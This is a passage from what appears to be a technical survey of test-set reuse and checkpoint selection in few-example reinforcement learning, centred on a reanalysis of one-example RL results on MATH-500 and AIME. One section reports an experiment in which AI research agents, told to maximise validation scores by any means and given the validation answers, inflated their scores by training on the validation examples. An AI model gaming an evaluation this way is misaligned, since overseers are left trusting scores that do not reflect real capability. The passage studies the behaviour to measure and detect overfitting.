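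The model at the $j$-th improvement depends on the test set only through the positions of the improvements so far. The first submission always counts as one, so with 50 queries there are at most $N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$ possible histories. A union bound over them gives the margin

$$\tau_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

where the $\delta_j$ are shares of the total failure probability. For seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, each share can be $0.05/7$. At the first improvement $N_1=1$, and at the seventh $N_7$ is about 14 million. The table gives the margins in percentage points for three sizes of test set, together with the margin for a single model that the researcher fixed in advance and tested once.

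| Problems | One model, tested once | First improvement | Fourth improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| 30 | 25 | 31 | 51 | 61 |

With 5,000 problems, the size of the full MATH test set, the guarantee is useful. A researcher could try 50 models in any way and still know the accuracy of the best one to within 4.7 points. With the 500 problems of MATH-500, the margin is 14.9 points, which is wider than most gains that papers report. With the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the margin is 61 points, which is too wide to tell a researcher almost anything. Bertran and colleagues also give a sharper formula for right-or-wrong answers, which can halve the margin when accuracy is far from 50%. Even with this formula, a model that scored 20% on AIME at the seventh improvement could have a population accuracy anywhere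 between 0.2% and 77%.

Reducing the margin at the seventh improvement to 3 points would take about 12,300 problems, or more than 400 years of AIME exams. The guarantee also holds only if the researcher sees nothing but the single bit. Anyone who watches the AIME score on a training dashboard gets far more information than the formula allows for.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar counting argument to agents that repeatedly revise themselves against the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether the system accepted each change. Its method, REUSE, divides the tolerated error among all possible decision histories, so that each acceptance is based on an exact test for the sample at hand.

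A bound is vacuous when it is too wide to exclude anything of interest, as at $n=30$. This line of argument then cannot certify the result, but that is not evidence that the researcher overfitted, because the bound has to cover every strategy the feedback rules allow, including deliberate attacks. The bound is wide mainly because there are only 30 problems, not because they were reused. A single model tested once on 30 problems already has a margin of 25 points, and the 50 queries multiply that by about 2.4, the same factor as at $n=5{,}000$.

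The margins also apply to the accuracy of a single model, whereas the usual claim in an RL paper is a gain over another model tested on the same problems. Much of the random error from sampling the problems cancels in that comparison, so a large gain can be well supported even when the worst-case margins on both accuracies are too wide to be useful.

For 100 checkpoints fixed in advance and 30 problems, the union bound gives a margin of 37 points. The normal model, with equally good checkpoints and eight answers to each problem, predicted that picking the best would inflate the score by about 5 points. The two figures are compatible because the 5 points is an average under that model's assumptions about chance, while the 37 points is a limit that must hold in nearly every case. Adaptive tuning may inflate the score by more than 5 points, but the theory can't be used to predict how much more.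 Bertran and colleagues started from the observation that heavily reused benchmarks such as ImageNet have shown much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Only scores on fresh problems can show whether the same is true of a benchmark with 30 questions.

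## How much test-set reuse has hurt in practice

Researchers who have measured the damage from test-set reuse have usually found it far smaller than the theory allows, often less than one percentage point. Most of this evidence comes from image classification, machine-learning competitions and small language models, with test sets of thousands of examples. The damage grows as test sets shrink, so the findings only partly apply to few-example RL.

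### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers for almost a decade on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures with 10 and 1,000 classes respectively. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with pictures from the same sources and the same instructions for human labellers. They then tested published models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures and 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

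Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. These drops were too large to be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about 1 point. Either researchers had adapted their models to the old pictures, or the new pictures were harder.

To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared weaker models with stronger ones, which mostly came later, after more rounds of tuning on the same images. The stronger models lost less accuracy on the new test sets, whereas they should have lost more if tuning had inflated their scores. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The ranking of the models barely changed.

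Accuracy on the new ImageNet test set depended heavily on how difficult the pictures were. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the set, which differed in how readily labellers had matched each picture to its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set for the first version, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. A small change in how people choose test pictures can therefore change scores by as much as the whole drop in accuracy.

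Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't detect whether reuse raised every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking would have stayed the same and stronger models would not have lost more. Detecting that would require a second test set from exactly the same source.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides such a second test set. It splits each competition's test data, usually at random, into a public part, which determines the scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

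Thirty-four of the competitions were scored by plain accuracy. In all but five outliers, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and these differences fell about equally on both sides of zero. Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions, since those submissions had the most opportunity to overfit. In two of the four, public and private scores differed systematically by about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of those two.

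All five outliers had small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues do not count them as cases of overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

Few-example RL uses test sets about as small as those of the outliers. The appendix by Roelofs and colleagues gives test-set sizes for 32 of the 34 competitions. Of the six with 400 or fewer public test examples, three are outliers, compared with two of the other 26. Chance also produces larger gaps on small test sets, so this does not show that the entrants overfitted. One outlier had 90 public and 210 private examples, which gives the difference between its public and private scores a standard error of up to 6.3 points.

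A competition to predict voting outcomes drew the most submissions, 35,247. Roelofs and colleagues give the size of its public test set as 249,344 in the main text and 696 in the appendix. If the smaller figure is right, this is the best evidence from Kaggle for a test set close in size to MATH-500. The gaps between public and private scores were about as large as random division would produce. But with 696 examples in each set, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. Averaging over submissions does not remove this error, because they all share the same division, so entrants could have inflated their scores by a point or two without anyone noticing.

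### Deliberate tuning on the test set

Tuning on the data used for the final score is common. For instance, the official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the same data it reports results on. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists this and other cases, and measures the effect of such tuning in a controlled experiment.

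1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test parts, with the validation and test parts equal in size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations of the hyperparameters, including the training seed, and train a model with each.
3. Select the model with the highest validation score and the model with the highest test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two selected models. The difference is the inflation.

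Both selections use the same 30 models and the same division of the data, so any difference between them must come from the selection rule. Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs for each of eight model types on each of five datasets, training 36,000 models in total. MNIST-1D is a small artificial variant of a digit-recognition task, and CIFAR-10 is the picture dataset. The other three test language understanding. The task in RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical.

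The table shows the range across the eight model types. The run-to-run spread is the standard deviation of test scores when researchers tune on the validation set. The last two columns give the number of the eight models that overtake a better one, first when only one model in each comparison is tuned on the test set, and then when all are.

| Dataset | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Run-to-run spread (points) | Overtaking, one model tuned on test | Overtaking, all models tuned on test |
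|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 | 0 |

Tuning on the test set inflated the average score in all 40 combinations of model and dataset. In 35 of them, the inflation was smaller than the run-to-run spread, so drawing new data and new configurations would typically change a single result by more than the inflation. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error from this spread but doesn't reduce the inflation. If both are 2 points, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points but is still inflated by 2 points.

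RTE is the closest in size to MATH-500. At 70% accuracy, a score on 509 examples has a standard error of 2.0 points. If the 30 configurations were equally good and had independent errors, choosing the best would inflate the score by about 4.1 points. The measured inflation was roughly one to two thirds of that, as expected when configurations share some errors and differ in quality.

Fregonara and colleagues also scored the selected CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' new test set. The small advantage from tuning on the original test set disappeared, with those models averaging 86.12% and the models tuned on the validation set averaging 86.16%.

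#### Tuning every model or only one

Tuning on the test set changes rankings less when every model in the comparison is tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a better one. When they tuned every model on the test set, two did. Those two differed from the models they overtook by only 0.30 and 0.14 points, and the top-ranked model stayed the same on every dataset.

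Equal tuning raises all the scores by similar amounts, so it preserves rankings and does little harm when researchers only want to know which of several models is best. This uniform shift could not be detected by comparing old and new ImageNet scores.

In few-example RL, the main claim is usually a gain over the base model. That comparison is unequal because researchers may have a hundred checkpoints of the trained model to choose from and only one base model. Selection therefore inflates only the trained model's score, and the reported gain includes all of that inflation. The same problem arises when researchers tune a new method on the benchmark and compare it with a rival's score copied from a paper that did not tune on it. The reassuring result about rankings applies to comparisons between RL methods that have had equally thorough searches.

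Even equal searches inflate some scores more than others. On RTE, the inflation was 1.3 points for the strongest model and 2.8 for the weakest, which narrowed the gap between them by 1.5 points. The ranking did not change because the gap was 14.6 points. A lead of two or three points, which is typical of comparisons between RL methods, could shrink or grow by half.

#### Longer and adaptive searches

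Fregonara and colleagues drew all their configurations at random, and they note that adaptive searches, which use earlier scores to choose later configurations, could overfit more. Agbaria's bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (2026), compares random and adaptive search on language models with 2 to 33 million parameters. It covers 480 searches of 30 trials each. Half chose settings at random, and half used an algorithm that proposes new settings based on earlier validation scores. Each trial also kept the best of 10 to 25 evaluations during training, much as an RL researcher picks a checkpoint.

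After 30 trials, the selected model's validation score exceeded its test score by an average of 0.2 points on SST-2, a sentiment task with 8,980 validation examples, and 0.9 points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task with 1,257. The gap levelled off in the later trials under random search but kept growing under adaptive search. Agbaria did not test this difference for statistical significance, so the result is only suggestive. Researchers who tune RL by hand also search adaptively, and they may use many more scores than these searches did.

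### Research agents and 32-token prompts

Bertran and colleagues used AI research agents to test whether overfitting is mild because successful strategies have short descriptions and so carry little information about the validation set.

Separate instances of the language model Claude Opus filled three roles. An explorer repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score. A compressor then read the record of this work and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reproducer received the description and the training data, but not the validation data or any of the explorer's code.

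The eight tasks included image classification, language modelling and the analysis of census data. At 41 points where the explorer had reached a new best score, Bertran and colleagues compressed its strategy into a short description. In 38 of these cases, the reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. Reproducers given an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions did convey the later improvements.

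Agents also needed little information from the validation set to find good strategies. When Bertran and colleagues replaced the scores with one-bit feedback from their version of the Ladder, the explorers did at least as well on all eight tasks.

They then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples and answers. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on a separate holdout. At all 38, reproducers with prompts of 128 tokens failed to match the validation score. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

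The agents had overfitted by training on the validation examples, which is much cruder than choosing among honestly trained models. The thresholds are also coarse. For a model with 50% accuracy, a 10% relative gap is 5 points and a 5% relative gap is 2.5 points. A checkpoint whose score was inflated by 2 points would therefore count as honest, and its reproduction would count as a success. The experiment shows that short descriptions can expose gross exploitation, but it cannot confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

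### Why the damage stayed small

Several compatible explanations for mild overfitting have support. The main ones are that competing models make similar mistakes, that successful strategies have short descriptions, and that researchers respond only to clear improvements. Each of these conditions holds only partly in few-example RL.

#### Similar models

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, counting two as agreeing on a picture if both were right or both were wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of pictures on average, compared with the 62% expected if the classifiers had made their mistakes independently.

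This agreement reduces selection bias because it means that the models' errors are correlated. For two models with the same accuracy $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the chance that they disagree is

$$\Pr(\text{disagree})=2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

The classifiers' average accuracy was 75.6%. With disagreement on 15% of pictures, the formula gives $1-\rho=0.41$. Since correlated errors multiply the inflation of the best score by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, this similarity would reduce the inflation by about a third. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound that accounts for similarity, which roughly quadruples the number of models researchers can test on 50,000 pictures while keeping every score within 1 point of its true value.

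Checkpoints from a single training run are probably even more alike than these classifiers, so the choice of benchmark problems should affect their scores in mostly the same way. But similarity does not protect against the noise from sampling answers, a kind of noise that trained image classifiers normally don't have.

If researchers picked the highest-scoring of 100 equally good checkpoints on 30 AIME problems, sampling noise would inflate its score by 5.1 points with eight answers per problem and by 1.8 points with 64. Few-example RL can therefore benefit from similar models only if researchers sample enough answers.

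#### Short descriptions

An RL recipe can also be described briefly. Identifying one training problem out of 1,209 and one checkpoint out of 100 takes about 17 bits, and the usual hyperparameters add little. But the bound for short descriptions is looser when there are fewer test problems. With 17 bits and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 12 points on 500 problems and 51 points on 30. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples in their ordinary experiments, for which the same calculation gives a margin of at most 4 points.

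The recipe also leaves out much of what determines a particular model. If a researcher retrains with a new seed and stops at the same step, the new checkpoint may lack the lucky advantage that got the original chosen. Retraining is therefore a useful test, for the same reason the fresh agents were. Over new seeds, it should on average reproduce a gain that comes from the recipe but not one that comes from a lucky checkpoint.

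#### Attention to clear improvements

How well the Ladder explains mild overfitting depends on how large an improvement must be to stand out from the noise. On ImageNet, even small improvements stand out. If two models disagree on 15% of 50,000 pictures, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.17 points, so a one-point improvement is almost six standard errors.

On 30 AIME problems with eight answers each, sampling alone gives the difference between two checkpoints a standard error of 2.9 points. A researcher who required an improvement of two standard errors would ignore gains below about 6 points. On MATH-500, with the same number of answers per problem and the same within-problem variance, the threshold would be about 1.4 points. Researchers often just keep the highest point of the curve, so this explanation gives the least support to few-example RL.

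### Large gains and small ones

In direct measurements with about 500 test examples, a search over 30 configurations inflated scores by less than 3 points on average. Inflation of this size could explain only a small part of the 18-point gain that Wang and colleagues report from training on one example. Other causes, such as a broken answer format in the baseline, could explain more.

The measurements are much less reassuring about small gains on a single AIME contest. If inflation grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the 1.3 to 2.8 points measured on RTE would become about 5 to 12 points on 30 problems. Averaging several answers to each problem would lower that estimate, and a longer or more adaptive search would raise it. A three-point gain on one year's AIME is therefore well within the range that selection alone could produce when researchers chose the checkpoint by its score on that contest.

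## Training on a single example

In the best-known result in few-example RL, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, on one problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Selecting a checkpoint by its test score usually adds only a few points, so it can explain only a small part of the gain over the untrained model, though it could easily produce the 0.2-point difference in average between training on 1 problem and on 1,209. Control experiments in the same paper suggest that most of the MATH-500 gain came from the model learning to finish its solutions with an answer.

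### Finding the training problem

Wang and colleagues drew the 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They trained the model on all of them for 500 steps, which is about 53 passes through the data, and recorded its average accuracy on each problem in each pass. If $s_{i,e}$ is the accuracy on problem $i$ in pass $e$, the problem's rank depends on

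$$v_i=\operatorname{Var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E}).$$

A problem that the model always solves or never solves has zero variance and ranks at the bottom. The method requires training on the full set before training on one problem, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it saves no computation.

The top-ranked problem is about wind pressure on a sail. The pressure $P$ varies with the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's velocity $V$, so $P=kAV^3$. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, which gives $k=1/256$. The task is to find the wind velocity when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The correct answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048}\approx 12.70$, but the answer key has 12.8.

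The untrained model could already reliably do every step except the last. Of 128 sampled solutions, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% in 12.8. Training rewarded 12.8, the less accurate answer. At a success rate of 6.3%, a group of eight solutions contains at least one that is rewarded with probability $1-0.937^8=0.41$. With 128 groups per step, about 50 would provide a training signal from the start.

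The main reported scores come from training on the problem ranked thirteenth, which asks for the slope of a line that cuts a chord of length 4 from a given circle. The untrained model solved this problem in 21.9% of 128 attempts. Training on the wind-pressure problem produced scores almost as high, with 72.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.0%. A high rank was not essential, since training on the problem ranked last of 1,209 brought the MATH-500 score to 72.2%.

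### Results on other models

The table gives the average score over the six benchmarks. Every result in the one-problem column uses the wind-pressure problem, and the next column gives the best result with 2 to 16 problems.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | A few problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
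| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | not tested | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

The gains are largest for Qwen models without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version of the main model starts at 35.6%, about the score the original reaches after training on one problem, and gains only 1.5 points.

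The distilled model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Training on one problem raised its average score by 6.9 points, but its scores began to fall after about 100 steps, and the gap between training on one problem and training on the full set was wider. Wang and colleagues cut its answers off at 8,192 tokens, which can lower the baseline score of a model that writes long solutions.

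Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.5 points from training on one problem and 2.3 from training on all 1,209. Almost all of its training runs began to deteriorate before step 200. On each of the two AIME contests, the best checkpoint from the one-problem run only matched the model's score before the run.

### How much selection could add

Because Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their average score on the six reported benchmarks, the inflation depends on how noisy that average is. They sampled eight answers per problem for the two AIME contests and AMC, and took a single answer at temperature 0 for the other three benchmarks. The single answer is nearly fixed for a given checkpoint, but small changes in the weights can change it, so the calculation below treats it as one random draw.

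With a within-problem variance of 0.10 on every benchmark, the squared standard errors, in squared points, are 4.2 for each AIME contest, 3.1 for AMC, 2.0 for MATH-500, 3.7 for Minerva and 1.5 for OlympiadBench. They sum to 18.6, so the six-benchmark average has a standard error of

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sqrt{18.6}}{6}=0.72\text{ points}.$$

Choosing the best of 100 equally good checkpoints with independent errors would then inflate the average by $2.51\times 0.72=1.8$ points, a tenth of the 18.1-point gain. Wang and colleagues report results on all six benchmarks for five of the problems they used as single training examples. Choosing the best checkpoint from all five runs would raise the inflation only to about 2.2 points.

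Individual benchmarks receive unequal shares of this inflation. If benchmark $b$ has standard error $\sigma_b$, choosing by the average inflates its score by

$$2.51\times\frac{\sigma_b^2}{6\,\sigma_{\text{avg}}},$$

which is 2.4 points for each AIME contest and 1.2 for MATH-500. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark inflates the scores more, by 5.1 points on AIME and 3.5 on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues used this second rule when they compared individual training problems. By that rule, the circle problem raised AIME 2024 by 10.4 points and MATH-500 by 38.4. Selection could therefore account for about half of the AIME gain but less than a tenth of the MATH-500 gain. Both shares would be smaller if the checkpoints truly differed in quality.

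One of their runs shows an effect of this size. When they trained on the wind-pressure problem with proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, the checkpoint with the best average scored 11.7% on AIME 2024, while the checkpoint with the best AIME score reached 16.7%. The untrained model scored 6.7%, so the gain is 5 or 10 points depending on how the checkpoint is chosen. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 1,209 problems, the corresponding scores are 25.8% and 34.6%.

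#### Comparing the two rules

Wang and colleagues say that choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark does not affect their conclusions, and they report each run's best score on every benchmark as evidence. The last column of this table shows the average of those scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

| Training problems | One checkpoint, best average | Separate checkpoint for each benchmark |
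|---|---|---|
| Circle problem | 35.7 | 36.4 |
| Wind-pressure problem | 35.0 | 36.6 |
| Both | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| 1,209 problems | 35.9 | 38.0 |
| 7,500 problems from MATH | 36.7 | 38.1 |

One problem produces most of the gain under either rule, but the finer comparisons depend on which rule is used. Changing the rule widens the gap between the circle problem and the 1,209 problems from 0.2 to 1.6 points and puts the wind-pressure problem ahead of the circle problem, and training on both no longer beats training on the full set. Each average has a standard error of 0.72 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1 point, and none of these rankings is secure. The data are compatible with 1,209 problems being a point or two better than one.

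Both columns also depend on selection by test score, so agreement between them cannot show that selection was harmless. A better check would be to fix the stopping point in advance or to choose checkpoints on other problems. The headline result of 35.7% would have been the same if the final checkpoint had been chosen in advance, because it comes from step 2,000, the last step of the planned run. But it is still the highest of about 100 scores, so random error probably raised it.

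Wang and colleagues also tested the selected models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions they did not use to choose checkpoints. On the 2,380 easier questions, training on the circle problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8% and training on the wind-pressure problem raised it to 52.0%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point. On the harder questions, training on the circle problem raised accuracy from 30.2% to 33.4%. These gains cannot have come from selecting checkpoints on ARC, but they may partly reflect answers that are easier for the checking program to read.

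#### Two copies of the base model

The untrained model's average score differs by 2.0 points between the downloaded copy and the copy saved by the training software. This uncertainty in the baseline is ten times the 0.2-point gap between training on 1 problem and training on 1,209. Most of the difference comes from AMC, where the two copies score 28.1% and 34.7%, and from MATH-500, where they score 36.0% and 39.6%. Wang and colleagues keep the downloaded model as their baseline because the saved copy's scores vary somewhat at random.

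The saved copy is the better baseline because the trained checkpoints went through the same saving process. The gain from the circle problem is 16.1 points over the saved copy, not 18.1. For Llama, the two copies differ by only 0.2 points, which leaves a gain of 1.3 points from training on one problem. Picking the best of 10 to 50 equally good Llama checkpoints would by itself add roughly 1 to 1.6 points, so the one-problem result on Llama is weak evidence of any improvement.

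### Gains after the problem is solved

Wang and colleagues use the term post-saturation generalization for the rise in benchmark scores after training accuracy levels off. Training accuracy leveled off before step 100 in both runs. They report an average gain of 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 for the wind-pressure problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 for the circle problem.

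The training objective contains an entropy term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible words, so the model still gives an occasional wrong answer after it has mastered the problem. Without these mistakes, learning should stop. GRPO gives rare outcomes large advantages, so each mistake causes a strong correction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy term makes the model try new ways of writing solutions and that training on the single problem penalises those that lead to wrong answers. They leave a rigorous test of this to future work.

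Their measurements fit the explanation. Without the entropy term, the scores improved little after step 150. Adding the term increased the average by 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature to 1.0 during training added another 0.8. Neither difference is much larger than the noise in a selected checkpoint's score.

By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the wind-pressure problem it was trained on mix the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, but its solutions to MATH-500 problems remain readable and accurate. This overfitting appears only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million sampled solutions to the same problem.

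Steps 1,540 and 2,000 have the best averages in the two runs, so selection affects the size of the late gains. Picking the best of 100 equally good checkpoints is expected to inflate the score by 1.8 points, which could account for about half of the 3.4-point gain. The 9.9-point gain is too large to explain this way, but it would overstate the late improvement if step 500 happened to be a low point on the curve.

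*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) looked for the same effect with eight training problems and found that the gain after saturation is typically smaller than the gain before it. The wind-pressure run fits this pattern, gaining 3.4 of its 17.4 points after step 100, but the circle run gained more than half of its total after step 500.

### Format correction

The untrained model must put its final answer in a box, a standard piece of mathematical markup that the checking program looks for, but only 59.6% of its responses to MATH-500 contain one. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 40% of the responses end in repeated text. The figure is about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2% for Llama, which may be one reason Llama has less to gain.

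The model might have been finding correct answers but failing to box them. To test this, the researchers had a larger language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere. The table shows MATH-500 results over the course of the wind-pressure run.

| Training step | Responses with a boxed answer | Accuracy by the checking program | Accuracy by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
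| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

At step 0 the two methods agree almost exactly, so the model was failing to produce correct answers, and the checking program was missing few of them. The model scored 36.0% and gave a boxed answer in 59.6% of its responses, so it was right in about 60% of the responses with a boxed answer. If it had finished the remaining responses with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 60% without any new mathematical skill. This estimate is optimistic, since the problems it left unfinished were probably harder than the others.

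Accuracy rose by 33.8 points in the first 60 steps, while the share of answers that were boxed rose to nearly 100%. The later rise of 4.2 points cannot come from more boxed answers, because their share fell slightly. But step 1,860 is the run's best checkpoint on MATH-500, and picking the best checkpoint could by itself add about 3.5 points to that score. Accuracy climbed steadily through steps 500 and 1,300, however, which suggests that some of the late gain is real.

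#### Rewarding any answer

Wang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. They compared this with several other treatments, which the table lists for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The entropy-only treatment uses no reward, and the worked-example treatment changes the prompt but not the model.

| Treatment | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Six-benchmark average |
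|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| Worked wind-pressure example in the prompt | 59.0 | 8.3 | 25.5 |
| Entropy term only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 8.8 | 25.0 |
| Reward for any readable answer, wind-pressure problem | 65.4 | 8.8 | 29.2 |
| Reward for the correct answer, cube root of 2048 only | 65.4 | 9.6 | 30.0 |
| Reward for the correct answer, wind-pressure problem | 72.8 | 15.4 | 35.0 |

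Rewarding any readable answer, correct or not, produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH-500 (80%) and 11.6 of the 17.4 points gained on average (two thirds). Training on all 1,209 problems with this reward gave nearly the same average, 28.7%. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. Each of these runs also went through checkpoint selection, so most of the inflation should cancel in the comparison. The 5.8-point difference is several times its standard error, which makes it the best evidence in the paper that the model can learn something from one problem beyond finishing its answers.

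On AIME, by contrast, rewarding any readable answer added only 2.1 points, and rewarding correct answers added another 6.6. Format correction therefore explains little of the gain, but AIME is also the benchmark where chance and selection matter most.

Reducing the training problem to its hardest step, the cube root of 2048, removed most of the extra benefit. Training on this step alone gave an average only 0.8 points higher than training on the full wind-pressure problem with the format reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer problem helps because it gives the model more varied reasoning to explore.

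#### A worked example instead of training

The worked-example treatment starts every prompt with the wind-pressure problem and a solution written by the model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this produced 7.9 points of the 17.4-point average gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after RL on the same problem. Changing the prompt thus produced 15.0 points of RL's 17.8-point gain, and it beat RL on Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025.

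The four standard worked examples from Qwen's evaluation software did much worse than the wind-pressure example and slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average, to 21.7%. Measured against the best prompt, the larger model's gain from RL is 2.8 points. That run had about 50 checkpoints, and selecting among them could explain more than half of the gain.

The downloaded model's failure to finish answers is real behavior under the standard prompt, and training fixes it, so the model's score is a fair baseline for measuring improvement under that prompt. But if the claim is that training on one problem improves mathematical reasoning, that baseline is too low. The fair comparison is with an untrained model that finishes its answers, and the gain is then much smaller.

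### Wrong labels and missing rewards

If the correct answer matters, training with a wrong one should lead to lower scores. Wang and colleagues changed the answer key for the wind-pressure problem and recorded each run's best scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

| Answer key | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8, the original | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4, wrong but sometimes guessed | 57.0 | 9.2 |
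| A wrong six-digit number that the model never guesses | 64.4 | 9.6 |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance, so the slight error in the original answer did no visible harm. With the answer 4, the model learned to give the rewarded wrong answer, and its benchmark scores were the lowest of the four. With the six-digit number, the model never earned a reward, and training had about the same effect as the entropy term alone. Even the model trained on the misleading answer scored 21 points higher on MATH-500 than the untrained model, so a large gain over the untrained model does not prove that the reward carried useful information. The gap of 10 to 18 points between the right and wrong answers does suggest that it did.

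Wrong labels in the full training set had a milder effect. Wang and colleagues altered randomly chosen answers by adding or subtracting small numbers or changing signs. The average fell from 35.9% to 34.6% when 60% of the 1,209 answers were wrong, and to 31.2% when 90% were wrong. The 31.2% average was below the result of training on the wind-pressure problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct answers.

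Training on the entropy term alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 63.4% after 20 steps, but further training soon drove it to zero as the model's output became random. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain also came from format correction. Ten steps of entropy-only training, which uses no answers, raised Llama's average from 17.5% to 19.5%, slightly more than it gained from RL on the wind-pressure problem.

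### Later one-example studies

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated one-problem training on two larger models, training each for 300 steps, and compared a problem selected by the variance method with randomly selected ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the variance-selected problem raised the MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 65.2%, random problems raised it to 58.7% and 63.0%, and the full training set raised it to 71.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variance-selected problem lowered the score from 32.5% to 30.3%, while the full set raised it to 38.6%.

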